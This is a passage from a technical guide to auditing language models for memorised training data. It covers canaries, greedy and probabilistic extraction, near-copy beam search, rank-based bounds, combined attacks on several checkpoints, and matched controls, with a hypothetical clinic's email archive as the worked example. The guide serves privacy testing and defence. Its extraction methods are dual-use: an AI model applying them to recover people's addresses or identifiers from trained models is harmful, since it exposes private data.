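The same arithmetic shows how Google could have missed what Diwan and colleagues found. If each of the 14,460 benchmark passages occurred five times in VaultGemma's training data, there would be 72,300 copies among 130 billion passages, and a million random draws would include about half a copy on average. At a success rate of 7.6%, the expected number of hits is 0.04, and Google would have reported zero about 96% of the time. Each passage would need roughly 120 copies for Google to expect one hit. This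 estimate is rough because the benchmark contains only a small part of the repeated text on the web, so Google had more chances of a hit than the calculation counts.

For the clinic, no hits from 10,000 randomly chosen letters would still be consistent with a hit rate of up to three in 10,000, or 60 letters in an archive of 200,000. That limit applies only to letters in general, so the engineers would need to sample signatures to set one for signatures.

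### Searching for identifiers

Random passages are an inefficient way to test for leaked contact details. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) estimate that the Pile's 383 billion tokens include about 12.6 million email addresses and 300,000 North American telephone numbers. At that density, about one in 600 random 50-token suffixes would contain an email address. About one in 25,000 would contain a telephone number, so a million draws would test about 40 of them.

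The alternative is to search the training data for strings that look like identifiers and test those. Subramani and colleagues wrote search patterns for email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. They added rules to exclude lookalikes such as book numbers, checked 1,750 matches by hand and kept the 483 that were genuine. They then gave Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each identifier. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the identifiers exactly under greedy decoding. The rate was 20% for email addresses, 14% for IP addresses and between 3% and 5% for telephone numbers.

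Even here, the overall rate depends on the mix of identifiers in the sample. Telephone numbers, which the model rarely reproduced, made up more than a quarter of the 483 identifiers tested but less than 2% of those in the Pile. Weighting each type by its estimated frequency in the Pile would raise the overall rate from 13.6% to about 18%.

Pattern searches also produce errors. Only about a fifth of the supposed telephone numbers were real. One of the false ones was 2147483647, a programming constant that begins with a Dallas area code. If testers leave such strings in, the test will partly measure how well the model reproduces computer code. Subramani and colleagues did not measure how many genuine identifiers their patterns missed, and no pattern of this kind will find a diagnosis in the middle of a sentence. The clinic's engineers can search reliably for patient numbers, which have a fixed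 format, but somebody will have to read a sample of letters to find information such as diagnoses.

Once testers have the identifiers, they have to decide how much of the surrounding text to supply. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes prompts that contain the exact text before the identifier, prompts built around the person's name, and general requests such as "please list some phone numbers". In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. When a biography appeared 16 times in the training data, attackers who had most of it could recover the missing details from an 8-billion-parameter model with nearly 100% accuracy, but attackers who had only the name did much worse.

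### Planting canaries

Wei and colleagues could make that comparison because they had written the biographies themselves. With real data, testers cannot choose how often a passage occurs, and they often cannot tell whether the model memorised a correct answer or guessed it. A canary gets round both problems. The clinic's engineers might go about it like this:

1. They invent 600 employees and write each a signature in the same form as Marta Ilves's, with four random digits in the email address.
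2. They randomly assign 100 signatures to each of six groups, which will appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. Wei and colleagues used the same numbers of copies.
3. They search the archive for accidental matches. Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with their planted texts, so that a text with four planted copies really had four.
4. They train the model, then test all 600 signatures, including the 100 that it never saw.

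The signatures with zero copies are the controls. They come from the same random process as the others, so if the model does better on the signatures it was trained on, training is the likely explanation.

Random assignment matters because differences between texts can be mistaken for effects of when they appeared in training. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of released open models whose developers planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data. On average, the models reproduced these no better than unrelated passages from the same library. Passages planted in the first 9 trillion tokens seemed to affect the models more than later ones, but the developers had used different passages in the two periods and could not rule out that the texts differed in complexity. Wei and colleagues, who assigned their texts at random, found the opposite. Their final model showed no measurable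 memorisation of texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, while texts that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread throughout. Developers who plant canaries early in training and add customer data late could therefore underestimate how easily that data can be extracted.

Counting successful extractions can miss weak memorisation, so testers also use exposure, the ranking score from the first canary experiments:

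exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank,

where |R| is the number of possible secrets and rank is the true secret's place among them by probability. Four digits allow 10,000 possibilities, so the maximum is log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3, when the true digits rank first. If they rank seventh, exposure is about 10.5. If they rank 5,000th, in the middle of the list, it is 1. The median for the clinic's unseen signatures should therefore be about 1, and a much higher figure would mean that something other than training is giving the digits away.

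For longer secrets, ranking every possibility takes too long, so testers compare the true secret with a random sample of alternatives. This works badly for the secrets that matter most, because if the true secret ranks above all 1,000 alternatives in a sample, the tester learns only that its exposure is roughly 10 or more. To estimate higher exposures, Carlini and colleagues fitted a curve to the alternatives' scores and extrapolated from it.

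Canaries have to be added before training, so they can't be used to test a model that has already been trained. They seem to do little harm to a model's performance. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in one training run, including one with canaries, and altered 1.8% of the training data. The model answered 55.15% of a set of benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for the same model trained without the experiments.

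### Stronger canaries

Developers who planted canaries in training data often reported little memorisation, while outside researchers kept extracting real training data from similar models. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this gap to the choice of test data. The developers' canaries were strings of random tokens, which are not especially easy to memorise, whereas attackers find whatever a model has memorised best.

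Panda and colleagues looked for canaries that are easier to detect. They made each one by adding a single secret token to an ordinary piece of text, and compared several ways of choosing that token: at random, from the rarest tokens in the data, as a token that rarely follows the one before it, as the token to which the model gave the lowest probability, or as a new token that appears nowhere else. They generated 1,000 canaries, fine-tuned models on half of them, and tested whether the models' probabilities revealed which half. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the test detected 4.2% of the canaries with random tokens and 49.6% of those with new tokens, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen canaries.

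That is their most striking result, but canaries with new tokens were not always the easiest to detect. In Llama 3.2 1B, the test detected 44.2% of random canaries and 28.2% of those with new tokens. Canaries with an unlikely pair of tokens were easier to detect than random ones in all ten models, though often by a smaller margin. Detection was also much harder when the models were trained to predict the whole text, as in pre-training, rather than just the secret. In that setting, the detection rates for Qwen2.5-0.5B fell to 0.8% for random canaries and 13.2% for those with new tokens. Bordt and Pawelczyk later repeated part of the comparison during pre-training and again found that canaries with rare tokens were the most easily memorised.

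These tests show whether a model was trained on a canary, and Panda and colleagues did not try to extract any. A detection rate of 49.6% therefore does not mean that half of the clinic's email addresses would leak. A new token is also very unlike an email address, which consists of common tokens in an unusual order. The other canaries in the data can affect the results too. In fine-tuning experiments, *Unmasking the Secret Code* found higher exposure for rarely repeated canaries when the data also contained heavily repeated ones.

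Carlini and colleagues advise choosing the canary to suit the question, with highly unusual content to approximate the worst case and more ordinary content to approximate the average case. The clinic would plant both kinds. Rare tokens would show whether training leaves a detectable trace of a single record, and invented signatures would show how many copies it takes before a stranger can extract the address.

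## Measuring how much can be extracted

Once the clinic's engineers have a list of passages to test, they have to decide what counts as extracting one. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*, describe four ways to define it. Testers can check the single continuation that greedy decoding produces, or work out how likely the model is to produce the right continuation when it samples. With either method, they can require an exact copy or accept a near copy. For one model and one set of Wikipedia passages, the four combinations gave extraction rates from 0.61% to 2.57%.

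### Greedy extraction

In the usual test, called discoverable extraction, the tester gives the model a prefix from a training passage, usually 50 tokens long, and counts a success if greedy decoding reproduces the next 50 tokens exactly. Carlini and colleagues ran this test on GPT-Neo. The extraction rate is the number of successes divided by the number of passages tested.

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) describes a faster way to get the same answer as generating text. The tester runs a whole training document through the model once. At each position, the model ranks every token in its vocabulary as the possible next token. If the true token ranks first at 50 positions in a row, greedy decoding would have reproduced those 50 tokens, so the tester doesn't need to generate them. Testing every possible 50-token suffix in a 1,000-token letter by generation would take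 951 × 50 = 47,550 passes through the model, while reading the ranks takes one. Testers who cut documents into separate blocks to save time miss any memorised passage that straddles two blocks, but this method catches it.

Greedy extraction fails if even one correct token ranks second, as with Marta Ilves's address. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from Pythia 12B. The model reproduced the first 36 tokens of a suffix but ranked the true 37th token second. Given that token, it would have ranked every later token first. With sampling, the model produced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

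Such near misses seem to be common. *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) estimates that existing greedy methods leave around 90% of partially memorised training data unexplored.

### Probabilistic extraction

Hayes and colleagues' alternative is to calculate the probability that the model generates the exact suffix. For a passage z with a prefix of a tokens and a suffix of T tokens, this is the product of the suffix's token probabilities:

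p_z = Pr(z_{a+1} | z_1, …, z_a) × … × Pr(z_{a+T} | z_1, …, z_{a+T−1}).

In n attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ, so to make it at least p an attacker needs

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

Suppose that the suffix has 50 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.97. Then p_z = 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22, and ten samples are enough for a 90% chance of extraction. Small changes in the token probabilities make a large difference, because the formula multiplies 50 of them together:

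| Typical probability per token | p_z | Samples for a 50% chance | Samples for 90% | Samples for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.22 | 3 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.91 | 0.01 | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.87 | 0.001 | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The tester can compute p_z without drawing any of these samples, because a single pass over the prefix and the true suffix gives the probability of every token. This takes no more computation than the greedy test. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results agreed with it.

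This calculation improves on the sample test plan for the clinic, which allowed 20 samples per prefix. Twenty samples would miss an address with a p_z of 0.01 about 82% of the time, whereas the calculation always finds it.

Greedy rates greatly underestimated what a persistent attacker could extract. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia models on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step (top-k sampling with k = 40). For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the greedy rate was 1.3%, but the rate reached 9.04% with enough attempts. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The two methods can also rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher probabilistic rate at every number of attempts.

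Greedy rates can, however, overstate what an attacker could extract by sampling only a few times. With Pythia 2.8B, the share of passages with an even chance of extraction matched the greedy rate only after more than 17 samples per passage. The first row of the table shows why. When every token in the suffix has a probability of 0.97, each one ranks first, so greedy decoding reproduces the suffix on the first try, while sampling usually picks at least one wrong token among the 50. An attacker who can choose the decoding method would use greedy decoding on that passage and sampling on others, so developers should report both rates.

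Testers also have to choose a cut-off, because a model has some tiny probability of generating almost any text. Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't recommend one. They suggest basing it on the type of data and the number of queries an attacker can make. In the clinic's case, a member of the public with 1,000 prompts a day would have a 63% chance per day of extracting an address with a p_z of 0.001. Several later studies use 0.001 as their minimum. Whether a match at that level proves memorisation is a separate question.

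The method can miss text that the model has memorized. Top-k sampling sets the probability of every token outside the top 40 to zero, so a single such token in the suffix makes p_z zero, even if the model gives every other token a high probability. When Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on web text, this capped the measured rate at about 1.5%, even with 100,000 attempts per passage. The calculation also covers only the exact suffix, so it doesn't count a copy with one comma missing.

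### Near-verbatim extraction

To count near copies, the tester adds up the probabilities of all continuations that are close enough to the true suffix:

p_{z,ε} = Σ Pr(v | prefix), over all continuations v with distance(v, suffix) ≤ ε.

The distance is usually the Levenshtein distance, which here is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. There are too many close continuations to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion 50-token texts differ from a given suffix by at most two substitutions. Sampling isn't practical either, since a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

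Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, search only the likeliest continuations. The settings below are the ones they used:

1. Start from the prefix, find the 40 most probable next tokens, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1.
2. Keep the 20 most probable of these partial continuations.
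3. Extend each of the 20 with its own 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates, and again keep the best 20.
4. Repeat until the 50th token, and this time keep all 800.
5. Discard every candidate more than five edits from the true suffix, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

The total is a lower bound on p_{z,ε}. The probability of each continuation in it is known exactly, but the search may have dropped others. A variant also drops partial continuations that can no longer finish within five edits, which leaves room for ones that still can and lets the search stop early on passages the model hasn't memorized.

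Keeping only 20 candidates can be enough for memorised text because a likely continuation can depart from the model's top-ranked token at only a few positions. A token that doesn't rank first has a probability of at most one half, so a continuation with ten such tokens has a probability of at most (1/2)¹⁰, which is below 0.001. Any single continuation that reaches 0.001 must therefore use the top-ranked token at 41 or more of its 50 positions, and the search concentrates on those continuations. It takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby* with a near-verbatim probability of about 0.01, it found 89% of the probability that Cooper and colleagues had estimated from 10,000 samples.

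Llama 1 13B's completion of the novel's sentence about careless people shows the effect. The greedy continuation ends in an ellipsis where the book has a full stop, so it fails the exact greedy test. The exact text has a probability of 0.143. All the near copies that the search found have a total probability of 0.716, five times as high.

Across 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, the rates were:

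| | Exact copy | Within five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The difference grows with model size. For Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*, counting near copies added 76 passages for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1,606 for the 70-billion-parameter one. For 1,289 of those 1,606 passages, the exact text had a probability of zero. The near copies often had only trivial changes. In one passage, only the spacing around a dash changed, and the probability of a near copy was 0.78.

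*Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) concluded the opposite, that partial leakage is no easier than exact leakage under common sampling methods. The *Gatsby* passages are hard to reconcile with that as a general rule, although the two studies may define partial leakage differently.

A five-edit allowance makes sense for novels and news articles, where a changed comma doesn't matter to the reader or the author, but it doesn't suit identifiers. If the model reproduces Marta Ilves's whole signature but writes 4418 instead of 4417, the output is within five edits of the training text, but the address is useless. For the clinic, the engineers could allow small differences in the surrounding text but should require the identifier to be exact.

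### A bound from token ranks

These results depend on the sampling settings the tester picked. Liu and colleagues wanted a measure that holds for any settings an attacker might choose, partly because, they argue, differential privacy doesn't directly limit extraction. They call a service (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to make it output any run of l tokens from a protected set of documents. Each extra unit of b doubles this minimum, so it is about 1,000 queries when b is 10 and about a million when b is 20.

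They estimate b as follows:

1. Run each protected document through the model once and note the rank r of the true token at every position.
2. For every run of l tokens, multiply the values of 1/r.
3. Take the largest product found anywhere in the protected set, p\*, and calculate b = −log₂ p\*.

A token ranked r-th can have a probability of at most 1/r. If a token ranks fifth, for example, four others are at least as probable, and since all the probabilities add up to 1, the fifth can't have more than one fifth. Changing the temperature (which makes sampling more or less random) or the value of k doesn't change the order, so the limit still applies.

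In the earlier example of Ilves's address, the model ranked seven of the eight tokens first and one second. The product is 1/2, so b is 1 and the attacker needs two queries on average. Under ordinary sampling, the same address had a probability of 0.14 and needed about seven queries. The two-query figure assumes an attacker who adjusts the settings for each token and already knows which one will be difficult. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no real attacker could do this, and the figure is meant to be a worst case.

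I would not use b as a single score for a whole archive, however, because the most extractable passage determines it.

If greedy decoding reproduces even one run of l tokens, b is 0. Most archives contain such a run, for example the confidentiality notice at the foot of every email. In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues report the share of passages that fall below each value of b, which is more informative.

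The guarantee also weakens as the protected set grows, falling by log₂ M bits against an attacker who would accept any of M protected passages. Suppose b is 20 for a set of 10,000 addresses. An attacker who wants one particular address needs about a million queries. An attacker who would accept any address could succeed up to 10,000 times as often, which lowers the guaranteed minimum to about 105 queries.

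The estimate also assumes that the attacker's best prompt is the original text. Liu and colleagues tested this on 200 Enron passages with a fine-tuned GPT-2. On average, using all the preceding text worked best, and prompts optimised by computer barely beat an ordinary 50-token prefix. But *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* reports that between 30.4% and 41.5% of sequences were easier to extract with a shorter prefix or a smaller model. For passages like these, the real b may be lower than the estimate.

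### Prefixes, attempts and checkpoints

Longer prefixes usually extract more text, up to a point. In their study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues varied the prefix from 25 to 800 tokens for a few titles. Longer prefixes extracted more of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from Llama 3.1 70B, but the gains levelled off, and parts of the book could not be extracted at any length tested.

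Hayes and colleagues found that each additional attempt adds less to the extraction rate, which rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Until the rate reaches its ceiling, going from 10 to 100 attempts raises it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

Attackers can also combine attacks. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) counts a passage as extracted if any one of several attacks recovers it. The researchers sampled 100,000 sequences from Pythia's training data and varied the prompt length, the model size and the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at one point in training). A combined rate can't be lower than the best single rate, so only the size of the increase is informative. Combining checkpoints gave more than 1.5 times the rate of any single checkpoint. Combining any two of the three factors gave two to three times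 the rate of the basic test, and adding the third brought a smaller gain. The published summary describes the overall effect as a doubling of the risk.

Different extraction attacks recover partly different passages. Some passages came out only with a short prompt, and others only from an earlier checkpoint. Adding random characters before the prompt also uncovered a few new passages, but removing or masking tokens inside it sharply lowered the extraction rate.

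More and colleagues took 2,000 items of personal information from the Pile and checked whether the right one appeared within the first 100 tokens of output. The best single model recovered 22.16% of them. Combining several model sizes recovered 30.97%, and combining several checkpoints recovered 33.07%. Removing duplicates from the training data lowered the rates, but combining attacks still extracted more than a single attack. Combined attacks on the deduplicated models extracted about as much as the best single attack on the models trained with duplicates.

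More and colleagues had two advantages that real attackers often lack. They could use checkpoints from the middle of training, which few developers publish, and they could check each output against the training data. Someone without that data who gets three different telephone numbers from three checkpoints still has to find out which is real. But many developers release several sizes of a model and then update them, often with much of the same training data. If the clinic's software company publishes a small and a large version and replaces both a year later, an attacker has four models to try. The engineers should test all four and report the share of addresses that can be extracted from at least one of them.

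### Average rates and individual books

In the study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 70B memorised about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. To get a figure for one book, they calculate p_z for each of its overlapping passages and then work out the book's coverage:

coverage(τ) = characters inside at least one suffix with p_z ≥ τ ÷ all characters in the book.

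The results for two novels, the first Harry Potter book and Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, were very different:

| Model | Book | Coverage at p_z ≥ 1% | At p_z ≥ 10% | At p_z ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
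| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

The 90.89% and the 0.6% are not directly comparable. The novels' passages start only ten characters apart, so each character falls inside about twenty suffixes and counts as covered if any one of them passes, whereas a random passage is tested only once. The two novels can be compared fairly because they went through the same procedure with the same model, and their coverage differs more than two hundredfold. Kadrey is a plaintiff in a lawsuit against Meta over its Llama models, and neither side could have learned from an average rate that the model had memorised almost none of *Sandman Slim*.

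The table also shows that a larger model does not always cover more of a book. At the 50% threshold, Pythia 12B covered more of *Sandman Slim* than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did, although both figures are tiny.

High coverage means that a tester can recover the book in pieces, each from its own 50-token prompt, but not necessarily that the model will generate the book from start to finish. When Cooper and colleagues tested this with Harry Potter on Llama 3.1 70B, the model produced a nearly perfect copy from just the first few words of chapter one.

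The share of heavily memorised books in the study is not an estimate for Books3 as a whole, because Cooper and colleagues drew only half of the 200 titles at random. They chose the rest, including lawsuit plaintiffs' books and well-known titles that they expected the models to have memorised. Scanning whole books also takes a lot of computing time. The study's 3,000 or so experiments took 394 days on a single graphics processor, or about three hours each. A developer can't scan every book in its training data this way, but it could scan the most popular ones and works whose owners have complained.

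### Images and diffusion language models

Testers prompt image models with captions and look for near copies, because an image model has no suffix to complete and two copies of a picture rarely match pixel for pixel. In the best-known test, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues took the captions of 350,000 heavily duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each with Stable Diffusion. When many of the 500 were nearly identical, which suggested memorisation, the team compared them with the original. They found about a hundred copies. Later that year, Webster's *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* reported similar results with far less computing. It also showed that models sometimes copy most of an image and vary one part, which a comparison of whole images can miss, so testers need to compare regions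 as well.

Some language models now use diffusion too. They start with blank tokens and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. This changes how p_z is calculated, because each token's probability depends on which others the model has already filled in. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) multiply the token probabilities along one random order, then average over many orders. Their estimates from 1,024 patterns of blanks agreed well with the results of 100,000 actual generations.

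The number of steps a diffusion model takes to generate text strongly affects how much can be extracted. If the model fills all the blanks at once, it can't use the first half of an address to predict the second. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, LLaDA-8B, on Enron emails and tested it on 3,000 addresses, allowing 10,000 attempts at each. Nine addresses had at least an even chance of extraction with a single step, compared with 179 with one step per token. An audit that uses only the fast settings, with few steps, could miss most of the leakage.

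Diffusion models may still leak less than ordinary ones. Luo and colleagues also trained one model of each kind with 1.1 billion parameters, using the same data and procedure. The ordinary model output 213 addresses and the diffusion model 16, even at one step per token. However, the test supplied only the text before each address, which is all an ordinary model uses. A diffusion model can also use the text after it, so for the clinic, the engineers should blank out only the address and keep the rest of the letter.

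### Software

Testers can use PrivacyGuard, a free library Meta released in 2025, to run greedy extraction and calculate p_z and the number of attempts needed. Melis, Grange and colleagues write in *PrivacyGuard* (2025) that they know of no other open-source library that systematically covers extraction attacks on language models. Older libraries such as ML Privacy Meter and DP-auditorium deal with membership inference and differential privacy.

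PrivacyGuard offers three rules for deciding whether an output matches. It can require the whole output to equal the target, require the target to appear somewhere in the output, or measure how many tokens the two share in the same order. The second rule is right for the clinic's addresses because it ignores the surrounding text but allows no error in the address. The library calculates probabilities only for exact matches. For near copies, testers need separate code for the beam search. Liu and colleagues have published their code for the rank-based estimate.

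Melis and colleagues tried the library on Pythia 12B with 10,000 Enron emails. With greedy decoding, the extraction rate was 4.5% for exact copies and 6.45% under the loosest matching rule. With top-k sampling, 1.4% of suffixes had a p_z above 0.5, and 6.8% had one above 0.01. A developer could publish any of these numbers as the model's extraction rate.

The same test can give different results. Hayes and colleagues had reported a greedy rate of 3.07% for the same model, also on 10,000 Enron passages with 50-token prefixes and suffixes. Melis and colleagues warn that the result is sensitive to how testers clean and select the emails, and that the earlier study doesn't fully describe its procedure. A usable audit report has to include the cleaning script and the list of passages along with the rate.

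## Checking that a match is really memorisation

A model can output the right text without having memorised it. Suppose Jonas Reth, a colleague of Marta Ilves, has the address jonas.reth@tarnfield.example. A model that has learned how the clinic forms its addresses could produce this one from his name alone, even if the training data contained none of his letters. The engineers would find the address in their archive and count it as extracted.

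Under the sample test plan, a single leak stops the release, so a false alarm could stop it needlessly. The engineers need controls that separate memorised text from text the model would have produced without seeing it in training.

### How false alarms arise

Some text is easy to predict. When Carlini and colleagues searched GPT-2's output for training data, their false alarms included the numbers from 1 to 100 and phrases repeated over and over.

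Short matches are a related problem. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* that a model has to memorise short snippets to be fluent in any language. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) criticise, in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, a recent study that counted any run of five words as extraction. The usual minimum for counting a match as extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

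A model may also have memorised a passage because its training data contained thousands of copies, in which case a match does not show that the model learned it from any one document. When Bordt and Pawelczyk gave a small open model the first 25 tokens of documents from its training data, it often reproduced the next 25 exactly, but many of these passages were software licences and other boilerplate.

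A model can produce a matching passage because the prompt already contains it. Cooper and colleagues asked a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages word for word. It succeeded with 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages written later, so success at this task is not evidence of memorisation. Prompts can also give away the text less obviously, when a program searches for a prompt that produces a chosen sentence. One published method treats the sentence as memorised if the program finds a prompt shorter than the sentence itself. Using a slightly looser definition of success, Cooper and colleagues found such prompts for Llama 2 13B, both for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The prompt for Brunson's remark contained several of its words.

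Search patterns for identifiers can also match ordinary text, such as the programming constant that looked like a Dallas telephone number. The personal-data detector that Google runs on its Gemma models' output can produce the same kind of false match.

Outside testers also usually can't look up the right answer. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the openings of 1,000 Pile passages chosen to be fairly easy, generated 20 continuations of each and picked the most likely one. At best, about 51% of the picks were right. They then tried to filter out the wrong ones with membership inference scores. With the best score, a cut-off that let through 5% of the wrong continuations kept only 41% of the right ones.

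### Comparing with text the model never saw

To find out how often a model produces the right text without having memorised it, testers can run the same test on similar text that was not in the training data. Cooper and colleagues call this a matched comparison. They did it with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public:

1. They drew 5,000 passages at random from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, which were in the training data.
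2. They drew another 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended.
3. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced what came next.

| Length of suffix | Trained passages reproduced | Unseen passages reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced unseen text about 24% as often as text it was trained on. Without the unseen text as a control, an auditor would have attributed the whole 7.54% match rate to memorisation, although predictability could account for about a quarter of it. The comparison doesn't show which matches those are.

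The problem almost disappears with 50 tokens. The 0.04% comes from a single passage plus a small statistical allowance, and that passage turned out to contain text from before 2024.

The clinic can't solve the problem by using longer suffixes, because an email address is only about eight tokens long. Its engineers need unseen addresses in the same format for comparison.

### Setting the threshold

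Greedy decoding gives a yes or no for each passage. Probabilistic extraction gives a probability, so testers have to decide how high it must be before they call a passage memorised. Cooper and colleagues set this threshold with a conformal test, which ranks each passage against the unseen ones. They calculate

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1),

where N is the number of unseen passages. Suppose that N is 5,000 and the testers will accept a false alarm for one unseen passage in 1,000. If the passage under test were just another unseen one, it would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking. Its chance of finishing in the top five would be 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. The threshold is therefore the fifth-highest score among the unseen passages, and testers call a passage memorised only if it scores higher.

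For OLMo 2 32B, this threshold was 0.95 with 10-token suffixes and about 0.000009 with 50-token suffixes. The common cut-off of 0.001 is therefore over a hundred times stricter than necessary for 50-token suffixes and far too lenient for 10-token ones. The longer suffixes produced fewer raw matches, but after subtracting the expected false alarms, Cooper and colleagues found memorisation in 2.64% of the passages with the longer suffixes and 1.06% with the shorter ones.

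Setting a separate threshold for each model also helps show whether larger models memorise more or just predict better. When Cooper and colleagues sampled from the full vocabulary, the rates at a false-alarm level of about 0.1% were 2.74% for OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, 3.68% with 13 billion and 3.70% with 32 billion. The rates for the two larger models differed clearly only at looser thresholds.

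The guarantee applies to one passage at a time, so testers who run 10,000 unseen passages through the test at the 0.1% level should expect about ten false alarms. A passage that falls below the threshold may still be memorised.

The result also depends on the quality of the controls. Twelve of the 5,000 supposedly unseen passages contained older text. Ten of them scored near the top and pushed the threshold up, so removing all twelve raised the measured memorisation rate at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%. Poorly matched controls can also make the threshold too low. A model trained on data up to 2023 has learned fewer facts about 2024, so the later entries may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to verbatim memorisation.

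With N controls, testers cannot certify a false-alarm rate below 1/(N + 1). The 100 invented signatures that the clinic's engineers kept out of training would let them certify a rate of about 1%. To certify 0.1%, the engineers would need 999. They can invent the other 899 after training, since controls must not be in the training data.

### Whole books

A single book has no population to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues compared each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data with a book the same author published after the training cutoff. They paired *The Da Vinci Code* with Dan Brown's *The Secret of Secrets*, and *The Hunger Games* with Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They removed quotations from older works, such as Poe's "The Raven" in Collins's newer novel. They then took the highest probability for any remaining 50-token suffix, rounded it up to the next power of ten,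 and used the result as the threshold for the older book.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. The passages above them covered 68.5% of Brown's older novel, 53.3% of Collins's and 31.3% of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost none of the fourth book, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*. The thresholds have no stated false-alarm rate, and another control book might have contained a more predictable sentence. But raising each threshold 100,000-fold still left 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4% of the first three books covered, so the finding doesn't depend on borderline passages.

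Most of this text would never appear in practice. An attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ samples for a 95% chance of producing a passage whose probability is 10⁻²¹. At 1,000 samples a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 samples per passage, an attacker could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% if near copies count. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the matched comparison and an attacker can obtain it within a realistic number of queries. An audit report should give both the share of text that passes the comparison, which describes the weights, and the share an attacker could obtain, which describes the risk from prompting.

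### Swapping the prefix

Unseen text shows how often a model guesses correctly, but not whether an address is tied to a particular document. A model may output a software project's support address in all sorts of contexts. Victor Maricato, in *Leak It*, tested for this by prompting the model twice:

1. Maricato took 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a telephone number.
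2. The model received the text just before the identifier and generated 32 samples. Maricato checked whether any of them contained the exact identifier.
3. Maricato repeated the test with a mismatched prefix, meaning text that did not belong with that identifier.
4. A document counted as leaked only if its identifier appeared after its own prefix and not after the mismatched one.

Pythia-6.9B leaked the identifiers of 83 documents:

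| Documents | Number tested | Leaked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 83 | 16.6% |
| With an email address | 300 | 64 | 21.3% |
| With a telephone number | 200 | 19 | 9.5% |
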